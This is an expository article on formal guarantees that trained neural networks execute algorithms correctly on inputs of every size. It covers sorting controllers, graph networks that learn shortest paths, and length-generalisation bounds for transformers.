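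One array of ten numbers, [8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7], can certify the quicksort network because the network receives only four yes-or-no facts, such as whether one marked number is at most as large as another and whether a pointer has reached the end of its range. The array produces every sequence of these facts that can occur. The bubble sort network that receives the numbers themselves has a much larger V, and Cai and colleagues did not verify it. For the proof, they trained a new network that receives comparisons instead.

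A program can work well and still be hard to prove correct. An earlier version of their quicksort generalised just as well in tests, but it had no operation for moving one pointer directly to another, so it involved more programs and more observations. This extra complexity made it harder to work out the cases, so they changed the algorithm.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof shows that the network computes the same thing as P, so it requires already having a correct program for the task. For sorting and addition, this makes the network redundant as a tool, and the result is interesting mainly because it shows that such a proof is possible. P also supplies the training traces. A network that learned from inputs and outputs alone could sort perfectly by another method and still fail the check, because the check compares steps.

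The proof assumes that the primitive operations and the stack, which are ordinary code, are correct. In quicksort, the primitive operations perform every comparison and swap, and the network decides only what to do next. The proof also depends on V being complete, which Cai and colleagues established by reasoning carefully about each task. They suggest that software might one day generate V from a precise definition of P.

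The most serious restriction is that the observations must be few. Cai and colleagues say their procedure is inadequate for inputs such as images of handwritten digits or speech samples, where the set of cases could be prohibitively large or infinite. For example, an addition network that received each digit as a picture would have to be right on every possible picture of a 7, and no list of test problems covers all of those.

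But their claim that neural programs need recursion to generalise looks too strong. The proof relies on the hidden state being reset, and a loop that cleared the state after every column would allow the same induction.

### Small views and discrete states

In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, a DeepMind preprint, Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) trained controllers that have no hidden state to reset. The task was sorting. One version received comparisons between all pairs of numbers in the list. After training on lists of 10 to 20 numbers, it sorted none of the test lists of 40 or more. Another version received only a fixed number of comparisons around four movable index variables, and it sorted all 100 test lists even at length 1,000.

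Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, here a small penalty for every step. The resulting programs needed fewer operations than a hand-coded quicksort. But the method of Cai and colleagues cannot certify these programs, because it compares each step with a reference program, and these programs improved by departing from their teacher. Certifying them would require a proof that they always sort. Since the controller has no memory, it is in principle a finite table that maps views to instructions, but the table is large. Li and colleagues estimate that their simpler interface allows 28^(3.48 × 10^10) programs, which corresponds to choosing one of 28 instructions for each of about 35 billion views.

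A system trained by reinforcement learning can sometimes be proved correct. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes a 2019 system by Thomas Pierrot and colleagues that learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle this way. A proof by induction shows that the system solves the puzzle for any number of discs, provided that the trained agent meets stated conditions on the base case and the recursive step. The system had a hierarchy of programs and tests for whether each had succeeded, so much of the proof's structure was there from the start.

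The smallest check of this kind for a language model is in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), a preprint about a small model that does arithmetic on an external sheet. At each step the model reads three cells and produces a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. Mohsenvand proves, in a proof checked by the program Lean, that the model is exact on inputs of every length if and only if it is exact on the 2,446 views that can occur. The model passed on all 2,446.

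Mohsenvand ran the check on the laptop graphics processor that runs the deployed model. The preprint proves that the guarantee holds despite small numerical differences, such as those that can arise when the same weights run on different hardware. It also proves that no finite test is enough if each step may read earlier steps as well, which is essentially the difficulty with non-recursive addition.

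Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning applies a similar idea to graphs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova published it in 2025 at the peer-reviewed International Conference on Machine Learning. Each node of the graph has one of a few discrete states, and a separate mechanism handles numbers such as edge lengths (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026, *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*). The network uses hard attention, which selects the best-scoring candidate instead of averaging over all of them (Mohsenvand, 2026, *Attention at Absolute Zero*). A person can then check each possible transition, and the result holds for graphs of every size.

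Here the finite set is the trained network's own transitions, and no program is extracted from the network first. A later result on graph networks and the Bellman-Ford algorithm starts instead from a low training loss. The method here still depends on supervision of the algorithm's intermediate states, known as hints. Without hints, its breadth-first search labels only 79% of nodes correctly on graphs with 64 nodes.

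Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this design to insertion sort in a preprint with tests but no proof. Each number in the list has one of six states, such as "the element to insert" or "no current role". After training only on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128. When trained without an extra signal for when an inner loop should end, it sorted no lists, even of length 16.

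Checking each transition separately would not be enough for this network as it stands. Whether it ends a loop depends on a weighted average over the whole list, and the weights change as the list grows, so its discrete states alone do not determine its next step.

The same preprint shows why such a check has to compare traces as well as answers. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a standard network with hints from insertion sort and decoded an answer from its internal state after each step. For half of the 64 test lists, the decoded answer was already sorted at step 4, although insertion sort never finished before step 14. The network was reaching correct answers by some other procedure, so a proof about insertion sort does not apply to it.

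### Proofs about an extracted program

Papazov and colleagues kept the persistent hidden state and tried to recover a small program from it. Their controller moves over an unbounded grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Its hidden state updates by h_t = A[x_t]h_{t−1}, where x_t is the symbol it has just read, so it is a form of the weighted automaton from the previous section. The training traces record what an expert program reads, writes and does next, but not its internal states or any division into subprograms. After training on 250 traces of decimal addition with at most three digits, the controller passed tests with 5,000 digits. Adding two numbers made of 5,000 nines took 50,070,010 consecutive steps, all of them correct.

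Tests alone are not enough, however. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two such grid programs and return an input length up to which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs. Moore's bound doesn't apply, even though both controllers have finitely many states, because a tester can't feed them arbitrary sequences of symbols. What a controller reads on the grid depends on what it wrote before, and whether a run ever reaches a faulty transition can be as hard to decide as whether a program halts.

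They also construct a wrong controller for binary addition with 14 states, only three more than the expert's 11. It matches the expert's every step on all inputs up to the training length but stops too early on some longer ones.

They therefore extract a discrete program from the trained network. In one method, they record hidden states during many runs, group those that lie close together, and merge groups until each combination of group and symbol leads to a single next group. If this produces a contradiction, they halve the distance that counts as close and start again. In the other method, the matrices contain probabilities. Further training pushes these towards 0 and 1, and they take the most likely entry in each column as the transition.

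Papazov and colleagues prove that eight extracted programs are equivalent to the expert on all valid inputs. Each proof matches the extracted states to phases of the expert's algorithm and shows that every permitted step preserves the match. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, generated the proofs. Papazov and colleagues state that they verified the arguments, and a program checks the finite list of transitions. The work is a preprint.

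The eight proofs are about the extracted programs, and applying them to the trained network requires an assumption. For the grouping method, the assumption is that every future run of the network stays within the extracted graph. The evidence for this is that the graph stopped changing after 23 sampled runs in one example.

With the probability method, the hidden state must always stay within a distance ε of the state it is supposed to represent. If μ is the smallest margin by which the right action outscores any other, and ρ bounds the rounding error in each score, the network acts correctly as long as μ > ε + 2ρ. Nobody has proved that the hidden state stays this close over runs of every length. A proof would need an invariant of the kind used to verify controllers that run over time.

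### Proofs about the network's own table

The networks in *Attention at Absolute Zero* learn only from yes-or-no answers, without traces, and the proof requires no reference program. Given a list of statements about parents and children, the networks decide whether one person is another's ancestor. A language model reads each statement, and a small trained network, called a block, connects the statements. Training lists had at most 16 statements, and the best blocks made no errors on test lists of 1,000.

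A block keeps three bits for every pair of mentions of people, and a bit that is on stays on. In each loop, a pair (i, j) can gain a bit if some third mention k passes one test with i and another with j. Each test depends only on a short input pattern for the pair being tested and on which bits are already on, and turning on more bits never makes a passing test fail. The trained block can therefore be written as a finite table, and two calculations on that table determine whether the block is correct for inputs of every size.

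To rule out a false yes, Mohsenvand maps every list whose answer is no onto one small template with two kinds of people, the descendants of the first person in the question and everybody else. Whenever some k gives a pair in the list a new bit, the image of k gives the corresponding pair in the template the same bit. By induction on the loops, every bit that a pair has in the list, the corresponding pair also has in the template. So if the block answers no on the template, it answers no on every such list.

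Ruling out a false no only requires checking the chain of statements that links ancestor and descendant, because any other statements can only add bits. The calculation searches for a set of bits that the block rebuilds whenever it joins two halves of a chain. If such a set exists, a chain of L statements produces a yes after about log₂ L loops plus a constant.

All 23 blocks that learned the task passed both checks, and Lean confirmed the proof for nine of them. The checks rejected all five that had not learned it. One of these five was right on all 3,000 random lists when it ran until nothing changed, but it failed on chains of four or more statements at the number of loops used in practice.

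The guarantee assumes that nobody in the list is their own ancestor, that each statement and question names two different people, and that the language model has read the sentences correctly. Only testing supports the last assumption. The larger model tested read 24,190 of 24,192 sentences correctly, and a misread sentence can still lead to a wrong answer. Mohsenvand also widened the argument about chains three times after seeing which blocks it missed. That doesn't weaken a valid proof, but independent checking would be valuable because this is a single-author preprint and AI systems produced its code and proofs under Mohsenvand's direction.

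Mohsenvand also cites a recurrent network for addition with a Lean proof that covers every length. Its training supervised the carry after every step, and a variant supervised only after the last step has no such proof. The source is a code repository without peer review. According to the repository, AI agents wrote and reviewed the proofs. Lean checks each step of a proof, so readers need not trust the agents about those steps, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem describes the network that actually runs.

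## Graph networks trained to compute shortest paths

The proofs in the previous section either compare a network with a reference program step by step or analyse a finite table that describes the network. Neither method works if the network handles real numbers, because there are too many cases to list. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) use another approach to prove that if a graph network reaches a low enough training loss on a few small graphs, it computes nearly correct shortest-path distances on graphs of every size. The loss has to include a penalty for every non-zero weight.

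A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. In the shortest-path problem, each edge has a length, and the task is to find the length of the shortest route from one node, called the source, to every other node.

### One rule for every node

The Bellman-Ford algorithm solves this problem by repeating one update. At the start the source has the value 0. Every other node has the value β, a number larger than all the edge lengths put together, which stands for "no route yet". In each step, every node v takes the new value

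x_v = min (x_u + ℓ_uv),

where u runs over v's neighbours and v itself, ℓ_uv is the length of the edge between u and v, and ℓ_vv is 0. Suppose an edge of length 4 connects the source to node a, an edge of length 1 connects the source to node b, and an edge of length 2 connects b to a. After one step, a has the value 4 and b has the value 1. After two steps a has the value 3, because the route through b is shorter. By induction, after K steps each node's value is the length of the shortest route with at most K edges.

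A message-passing graph network has the same form. Each node holds a list of numbers, and each layer updates these lists in three stages. A small network turns each neighbour's numbers and the length of the connecting edge into a message. A fixed operation, such as a sum, a mean or a minimum, combines the messages. Another small network then computes the node's new numbers from its old ones and the combined message. All nodes use the same weights, so the network can run on a graph of any size.

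If the fixed operation is the minimum, the network only has to learn a function of two numbers, the neighbour's value and the edge length, to perform a Bellman-Ford step. At a node with a thousand neighbours, the network applies this function a thousand times and keeps the smallest result. A graph with a single edge uses the same function, so the network's behaviour on it gives information about its behaviour on much larger graphs.

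### Eight graphs for five weights

Nerem and colleagues begin with the smallest network that can perform one Bellman-Ford step. It computes

h_v = σ(c · min σ(p·x_u + q·ℓ_uv + b) + b′),

where σ is the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The five weights are p, q, b, c and b′. Setting p = q = c = 1 and b = b′ = 0 gives the Bellman-Ford step, but so does p = q = ½ and c = 2. Tests can therefore fix the products cp and cq at best, and these are all that matters.

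The base set has eight graphs. Four consist of a single edge, with lengths 2, 4, 6 and 8. The source is at one end, and the correct output at the other end is the edge's length. The network's output there could fail to depend on the length in two ways: the minimum might come from the node's own value β, or the inner ReLU might return 0. In either case the output would be the same for every length to which this applies. Since the correct outputs are at least 2 apart, each failure can affect at most one of the four graphs. For at least two graphs, then, the output lies on the straight line

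cq · (length) + (cb + b′).

Two points determine a line, and both points are close to the line where output equals length. So cq must be close to 1 and cb + b′ close to 0.

The other four graphs have two edges, the second of length 0, and start after one Bellman-Ford step. The middle node already has the right value and only has to pass it on, which forces cp towards 1 by the same argument. The source's correct output of 0 rules out settings in which the inner ReLU is flat for small inputs.

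If every output on the eight small graphs is within ε/20 of the correct value, for some ε between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that on every graph the output at each node lies between (1 − ε)d − ε and (1 + ε)d + ε, where d is the correct result of the step. The edge lengths must be non-negative and add up to less than β. With ε = 0.1, for example, errors below 0.005 on the eight graphs guarantee an output between 89.9 and 110.1 wherever the correct result is 100.

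### A loss with a known minimum

Practical networks have many more weights, and low error on a few small graphs no longer determines what they compute. The main theorem therefore uses a different loss. It covers networks with L layers that combine messages by the minimum, and whose small internal networks have m layers each. The target is K steps of Bellman-Ford, with K at most L. The loss is

(mean absolute error on the training nodes) + η · (number of non-zero weights),

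where η sets the price of a weight.

The training set must include three kinds of graph:

- Paths with K + 1 edges, which start after one Bellman-Ford step. The first edge has a whole-number length from 0 to 2K, one later edge has length 0 or 2K + 1, and all other edges have length 0.
- A path with one edge of length 1, and a path with edges of length 1 and 0.
- A ladder-shaped graph, which forces the network to use K layers properly.

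Let M be the number of training nodes that the source can reach, and let S = mL + mK + K. The smallest possible loss is ηS. Suppose η is below 1/(2MS) and a network's loss is within ε of the minimum, for some ε below η. Then its output at every node of every graph lies between (1 − Mε)d and (1 + Mε)d, where d is now the correct result of K steps. The proof in the appendix ends with 2Mε in place of Mε, because it bounds two errors by Mε each and adds them. The stated bound still follows, since the errors on all M nodes add up to at most Mε.

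Unlike in most training, the lowest possible loss is known in advance here, so anyone with the weights and the training set can subtract it from the network's loss and get a guarantee for all graphs. One extra non-zero weight would add η to the loss, which is more than ε, so a network that qualifies has exactly S non-zero weights. The check therefore consists of counting the non-zero weights and measuring the training error. A customer who can only query the network cannot do this check because it requires access to the weights.

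For two steps, two layers and m = 1, S is 6. If the later edge can be any edge after the first, the smallest training set has 18 graphs with 71 nodes. Then η must be below 1/852, and guaranteeing 1% accuracy requires a mean training error of at most about 0.00014.

### Why fewer weights cannot fit the training set

A network with S non-zero weights can perform Bellman-Ford exactly, which gives a loss of ηS. Nerem and colleagues count the non-zero weights that two of the training graphs require to show that no network has a lower loss.

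The path with one edge has two nodes, with correct values 0 and 1. If the update network in some layer ignored its input, both nodes would have the same numbers after that layer and every later one, so their outputs would be equal. Every update network's output must therefore depend on its input, which requires at least one non-zero weight in each of its m layers. A graph network with L layers therefore needs at least mL non-zero weights.

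The ladder has two parallel tracks of nodes. Edges along a track have length 0, and edges that cross to the next position on the other track have length 1. The source is at the start of one track, so after K steps the node at the end of that track should have the value 0 and the node at the end of the other should have the value 1. Apart from the first pair, the two nodes at each position start with equal values and have edges of the same lengths. A layer can carry the difference between the tracks at most one position further, and only if its messages depend on both the neighbours' values and the edge lengths, so the network needs K such layers. Each needs two non-zero weights at the first stage of its message network, one for each kind of input, and one at every later stage. That adds K(m + 1) weights, for a total of S.

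A network that gives two nodes the same output when their correct values differ by 1 has a mean error of at least 1/M. The limit on η ensures that this error raises the loss by more than having fewer weights could lower it.

With only S non-zero weights, the network's K working layers reduce to

h_v = μ_k · min (h_u + ν_k·ℓ_uv),

with one number per node and two constants per layer. The longer training paths then determine these constants in much the same way as the eight graphs do for the small network. The first edge's length reaches the output multiplied by all the μ's, and each later edge's length reaches it multiplied by its own ν and the remaining μ's. All these products must be close to 1. The network may still double every value in one layer and halve it in the next. An induction over the K steps shows that it follows Bellman-Ford up to such changes of scale.

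### What training achieved

Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot directly minimise the number of non-zero weights, because that number changes in jumps. Nerem and colleagues instead trained with squared error and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push unneeded weights towards zero. The theorem covers a different loss, which can be computed after training. Nerem and colleagues report that the networks trained with the L1 penalty met the theorem's condition. Gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so a strict check would normally require setting the tiny weights to zero and measuring the error again.

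In the simplest comparison, two single-layer networks learned one Bellman-Ford step and reached the same training error, 0.002. Their average relative error on 200 test graphs, some with up to 200 nodes, was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it. For two-layer networks trained on two steps, the test errors were 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

Nerem and colleagues also tested the two-step networks on sparse random graphs, with either one pass or three passes in a row. Three passes should give six Bellman-Ford steps.

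| Test error | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, L1 penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| One pass, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Three passes, L1 penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |
| Three passes, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |

On a single pass, neither network got worse as the graphs grew. The shared local rule probably explains this, while the penalty made the rule more accurate. The penalty helped less in a narrower two-layer network, where it reduced the single-pass error only from about 0.030 to 0.018.

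The guarantee covers K steps on a graph of any size. A two-step network cannot find the length of a hundred-edge route in one pass, and the permitted error grows with each further pass. If each pass may be off by 1%, fifty passes may overstate a distance by up to 64%. The errors did not build up this way over three passes, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Nerem and colleagues also built much of the answer into the architecture by having it take a minimum, as the algorithm does.

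### Which other algorithms a graph network can learn

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, give general conditions under which finitely many training graphs are enough to bound a network's error on every input. First, there must be a measure of distance between inputs such that, for any radius r, there is a finite set of inputs with every possible input within r of at least one member. Second, the outputs of the network and of the target must each change by at most B per unit of distance. If the network is within δ of the target on that finite set, it is within 2Br + δ of the target everywhere, because moving from a new input to the nearest training input changes each of the two outputs by at most Br.

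A finite set can come close to graphs of every size because some ways of combining messages do not depend on the number of neighbours. Under a mean, a node with a million neighbours, half of one kind and half of another, gets the same result as a node with one neighbour of each kind. A minimum depends only on which distinct messages arrive. Wittig and colleagues prove that networks with means, minima, maxima or suitably normalised sums meet their conditions. During training, a penalty limits B through an upper bound that can be calculated from the weights.

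The result covers K steps of Bellman-Ford and PageRank, which scores each node from its neighbours' scores. Stopping PageRank after K steps leaves an error of at most ξ^K, where ξ is a fixed damping factor. With ξ = 0.85, 29 steps bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size. The knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit) is also covered if the number of items is bounded, even if the weight limit grows. But the general theorem shows only that a suitable training set exists, and finding it may take a lot of computation.

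Wittig and colleagues construct a training set for Bellman-Ford with only K + 1 paths, and use a weighted L1 penalty that works with gradient descent. If the loss is within ε < ½ of its minimum, the error on a distance d is at most ε(d + 1). This bound requires the network to have exactly K layers and a single number in each combined message, and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with K. In tests on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes, the average error was between 0.0032 and 0.0033, compared with 0.0053 to 0.0061 for an ordinary L1 penalty.

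They also prove that some tasks cannot be learned from any training set. No standard message-passing network can approximate shortest-path distances if nothing marks the source. In their tests, networks without the mark had errors between 0.82 and 0.99, while networks with it had errors below 0.004.

Standard networks also cannot approximate the total length of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the nodes. For example, one graph has six nodes in a ring of edges of length 1, with three edges of length 10 between opposite nodes. Another has two triangles with edges of length 1, joined by three edges of length 10. In both graphs every node has two short edges and one long one, so every node receives the same messages in every layer, and the network gives the same output for both graphs. But the minimum spanning tree has length 5 in the first graph and 14 in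 the second. Marking one node does not solve the problem in general, and Wittig and colleagues use a more expressive design for it.

The result about counting neighbours is weaker. A network that adds up messages can count a node's neighbours, but these counts have no upper limit, so no finite set of graphs comes close to all the others in the sense the general theorem requires. The theorem therefore does not apply, but a finite set of examples can still fix a network's behaviour. For instance, a single example fixes the behaviour everywhere of a network that can only multiply the number of neighbours by one weight.

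### Exact execution from binary instructions

Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* that the theorem about low loss does not show that training will reach a low loss. They prove a result about training, and it guarantees exact execution.

In their design, each node stores a string of bits. Each training example is an instruction for a single node rather than a graph, and it pairs a pattern in one block of the bits with the bits to write in response. Many copies of a small network learn the same instructions from different random starting weights. In use, every node averages the copies' outputs and rounds each result to 0 or 1 before it sends any messages. If an average is on the right side of the threshold, rounding removes its error completely, so errors don't build up over later steps.

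The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, for which theory can predict the result of gradient descent. It also limits each node to D neighbours and each stored number to l bits. Under these conditions, a large enough set of copies executes the algorithm without error, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The result applies to any algorithm in which nodes compute with bounded memory and exchange messages of bounded size with their neighbours.

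For Bellman-Ford, the number of training examples grows in proportion to l·D². The graph can have at most 2^l − 1 nodes, because each node needs its own identification number. The required number of copies grows like l²D⁴, plus a term that depends on the logarithm of the graph's size. With l = 10 bits and D = 4 neighbours, l²D⁴ is 25,600, before any constant factor. Message flooding, which spreads a message through the graph, needs no identification numbers and so has no fixed size limit.

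Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues were able to train networks only for message flooding. On all trees with seven nodes, accuracy reached 100% with far fewer copies than the theory requires. For Bellman-Ford, they checked that the instructions are correct but did not train a network on them. Whoever writes the instructions must already know the algorithm, as with the execution traces in the previous section. The theorem does not strictly apply to any trained network, because real networks have finite width. However, the node states are discrete, so in principle each step could be checked.

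## Transformers on inputs longer than any seen in training

Every position in a transformer can draw on all earlier positions at once, whereas a node in a graph network receives messages only from its neighbours. A longer input can therefore produce totals and averages that no shorter input produces, so a transformer that handles short strings correctly may go wrong on long ones. For some classes of transformers, there is a known length such that any two transformers in the class that agree on all strings up to that length agree on all strings, but for one natural class, no algorithm can calculate such a length.

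A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. At first, this list depends only on the letter at that position (in a language model, the word or part of a word). Each layer then updates the lists in two stages. In the first stage, called attention, the layer takes each position and computes a score for it and for every earlier position. It takes the exponentials of these scores and divides each by their total to get weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to average the numbers from these positions. In the second stage, a small network transforms the result at each position separately. The formulas are the same at every position, so the transformer can run on strings of any length. To classify a string, we read a yes or no from the output at its last position.

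If all the scores are equal, attention takes a plain average. Suppose every a contributes 1 and every b contributes −1. Then the average is positive exactly when the string has more a's than b's, however long it is.

### C-RASP, a language of counts

C-RASP is a small programming language for computations of this kind. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far satisfy some condition, add and subtract multiples of such counts, and compare the result with a constant. It can also combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the program for majority (more a's than b's) is the single condition #a − #b > 0 at the last position, where #a and #b are the numbers of a's and b's so far.

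A slightly longer example comes from Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. It recognises balanced brackets nested at most four deep, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one:

- at every position, 0 ≤ #a − #b ≤ 4;
- at the last position, #a = #b.

The string aabb passes because the difference goes 1, 2, 1, 0, but abba fails because the difference is −1 after the third letter.

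The depth of a program is the number of counts nested inside one another. Majority has depth one, and the bracket program has depth two because it checks "at every position" by counting the positions where the condition fails and requiring that count to be 0. Depth matches the number of layers in a transformer. C-RASP programs accept exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention.

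As with finite automata, a C-RASP program can agree with the target on every short string and still be wrong on longer ones. The program "#a − #b > 0 and #a + #b ≤ 1,000" agrees with majority on every string of up to 1,000 letters and rejects everything longer. It is hardly longer than the majority program, since the number 1,000 takes only ten bits to write. Any guarantee about longer strings must therefore account for the size of the program's constants as well as the number of its conditions.

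### Generalisation past an unstated length

Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short program in a language related to C-RASP can solve. Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and colleagues proved a version of this in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). They showed that, for every task C-RASP can express, an idealised learner becomes correct on all lengths once its training strings are long enough.

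The theorem uses a style of argument that dates back to E. M. Gold in 1967. In the basic version, the learner goes through a list of all programs, starting with the simplest, and returns the first one that fits every training string. Only finitely many programs come before the first correct one, and each of them is wrong on some string. Once the training strings include one such string for each of these programs, the learner returns the correct program, and longer training strings never change its answer.

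This argument doesn't establish how long the strings have to be. The learner can't compute this from its data either, because a program that has fitted every string so far may still fail on the next length. If the required length is a million letters, the theorem still holds, but an experimenter with strings of a hundred letters will see only failure.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies when it is possible to compute in advance a training length that suffices for generalising to all longer inputs. It measures a function's complexity by the size of its shortest description, or by a similar measure such as an automaton's number of states. A class of functions has non-asymptotic length generalisation if there is a learner and a computable function N such that the learner identifies every function in the class exactly from its values on all strings of length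 up to N(c), where c is that function's complexity.

The smallest possible N(c) is the length complexity, the shortest length at which any two different functions of complexity at most c differ on some string no longer than that. If the training strings are all shorter, two of these functions can fit the same data, and any learner gets at least one of them wrong. A learner that sees all strings up to the length complexity and returns the simplest function consistent with them is always right, because every wrong function that is at least as simple as the right one disagrees with the data on some string.

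### Why a computable bound means decidable equivalence

Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound on the length complexity exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. The proof assumes that we can run any description on any string and that, for each c, only finitely many descriptions have complexity at most c and we can list them.

Suppose first that we can compute a bound N(c). Then we can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent by running both on every string of length up to N(c), where c is the larger of their complexities. They are equivalent exactly when they agree on all of these strings, because any two different functions of complexity at most c differ on at least one of them.

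Suppose instead that we have an algorithm that decides equivalence, and we want a bound for complexity c. We list all the descriptions of complexity at most c and apply the algorithm to every pair. For each pair that isn't equivalent, we run both descriptions on longer and longer strings until they differ. This search always ends, because we already know that a difference exists. The longest string we need for any pair gives the exact length complexity.

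Finite automata satisfy the condition, with Moore's bound as N(c). Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages, fail it because no algorithm can decide whether two of them generate the same strings. They therefore have no computable bound, although Gold's argument still applies to them.

### Bounds for one and two layers

For small C-RASP programs, Chen and colleagues found explicit bounds. A program in their one-layer class works on strings of zeros and ones and tests a single inequality,

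a·(number of ones) − b·(length) − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most T. Majority is the case a = 2, b = 1, d = 0. Two programs of this kind that agree on all strings up to a length proportional to T² agree everywhere. In the two-layer class, the first layer has K conditions, each of which tests whether the proportion of ones so far exceeds a threshold. The second layer compares a weighted total of how often they held with a multiple of the length. The bound there is T raised to a power proportional to K.

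The two-layer class leaves out constant offsets, such as the 4 in #a − #b ≤ 4. Yang and colleagues prove that it therefore cannot express the bracket language at any nesting depth.

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) take two transformers f and g and a long string x, and construct a short string z on which each transformer gives nearly the same output as it does on x. If f and g agree on all short strings, they also nearly agree on x, because f(x) ≈ f(z) = g(z) ≈ g(x). Wittig and colleagues used much the same step for graph networks, replacing a new graph with a nearby training graph.

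In a one-layer transformer, rounding allows a short string to produce nearly the same output as a long one. The model of Izzo and colleagues multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length, so attention concentrates more on the highest-scoring positions as the input grows. Past a certain length, the weights of all other positions round to 0, and the layer takes a plain average over the positions that share the highest score. Its output then depends almost entirely on the proportions of the different letters among those positions, and a shorter string can have nearly the same proportions.

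The length at which this happens is 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between the highest score and any lower one. With 16 bits, this length is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and about 4.3 billion for a gap of ½. The full bound is proportional to the larger of this length and a second quantity. That quantity grows with the size of the weights and with the sixth power of the number of letters, and is inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error. The conclusion is approximate, in that if the outputs are within ε on short strings, they are within a constant multiple of ε on long ones.

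Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two layers with exact arithmetic. They choose the short string at random and show that it works with positive probability. The proof requires that the outputs of the small networks between attention layers change at most in proportion to any change in their inputs.

### No computable bound for two-layer C-RASP

Yang and colleagues proved that no computable function bounds the length complexity of C-RASP in general, even at depth two. They did this by turning polynomial equations into C-RASP programs.

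Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. We can break any such equation into steps of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z. We then represent the value of x by the number of times the letter x occurs in a string.

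The condition #x = c then expresses the first kind of step, and #x + #y = #z expresses the second. Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP cannot multiply one count by another. Yang and colleagues solve this with repeated blocks. For 2 · 3 = 6 the string is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

where the spaces are only there to make it readable, and Y and Z are extra letters that help with the checking. There are two x's, three y's and six z's.

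The program checks that the letters come in the right order and that y and Y alternate. It also checks that at every y, the number of z's so far exceeds the number of Z's by exactly the number of x's, and that at every Y, the two numbers are equal. Each block must therefore contain as many z's as there are x's. Since there is one block for each y, the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. All of these checks only compare counts.

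To encode a whole equation, the program joins the strings for the steps with a marker between them. It requires each variable to have the same count in every part that uses it. The finished program accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution.

If an algorithm could decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent, it could compare this program with one that rejects everything, and so decide whether the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide that in general, so equivalence is undecidable, and by the theorem of Chen and colleagues there is no computable bound. The same holds for two-layer transformers that round everywhere except inside attention, and for any class that contains them.

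This is consistent with the two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues. Yang and colleagues point out that every known way of turning a C-RASP program into a transformer uses a function that jumps suddenly, such as rounding. Testing whether two counts are exactly equal seems to require such a jump, and Izzo and colleagues rule it out by requiring gradual change.

### How a length can exist without being computable

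For any program size, the length complexity is finite because there are only finitely many pairs of programs to compare. We could run all the programs on longer and longer strings and record the longest first difference found so far. This record eventually reaches the correct value and stays there, but it is hard to know when that has happened. Among the pairs that have agreed so far, some are equivalent and will never differ, while others may differ at a length we haven't reached, and no algorithm can always tell these cases apart. Papazov and colleagues had the same problem with programs that read and write on a grid.

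The smallest solution of even a simple equation can be very large. For x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1, it has x = 1,766,319,049. A C-RASP program for this equation needs only a handful of steps, but the shortest string it accepts has more than 3 × 10^18 letters, because one of the letters has to occur x² times. On all shorter strings, it behaves like a program that rejects everything. Number theory provides a way to find the solution of this equation, but no method does this for equations in general, and for any computable function, there are program sizes at which the length complexity exceeds it.

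The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs of a given size. Somebody may still prove that two particular programs are equivalent, or that a particular trained transformer is correct, by using facts specific to them.

### Rounding inside attention

Yang and colleagues also found a restriction that restores a computable bound. In the positive fragment of C-RASP, a program may add counts but not subtract them, and it may only compare the total with a nonnegative constant. It can therefore count up to a fixed threshold, as in "at least five a's", but can't compare two counts that both keep growing, as majority requires.

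This fragment corresponds to transformers that also round inside attention. If such a transformer spreads its attention evenly over too many positions, each weight becomes too small for the available bits and rounds to 0, so the transformer can attend evenly to only a limited number of positions.

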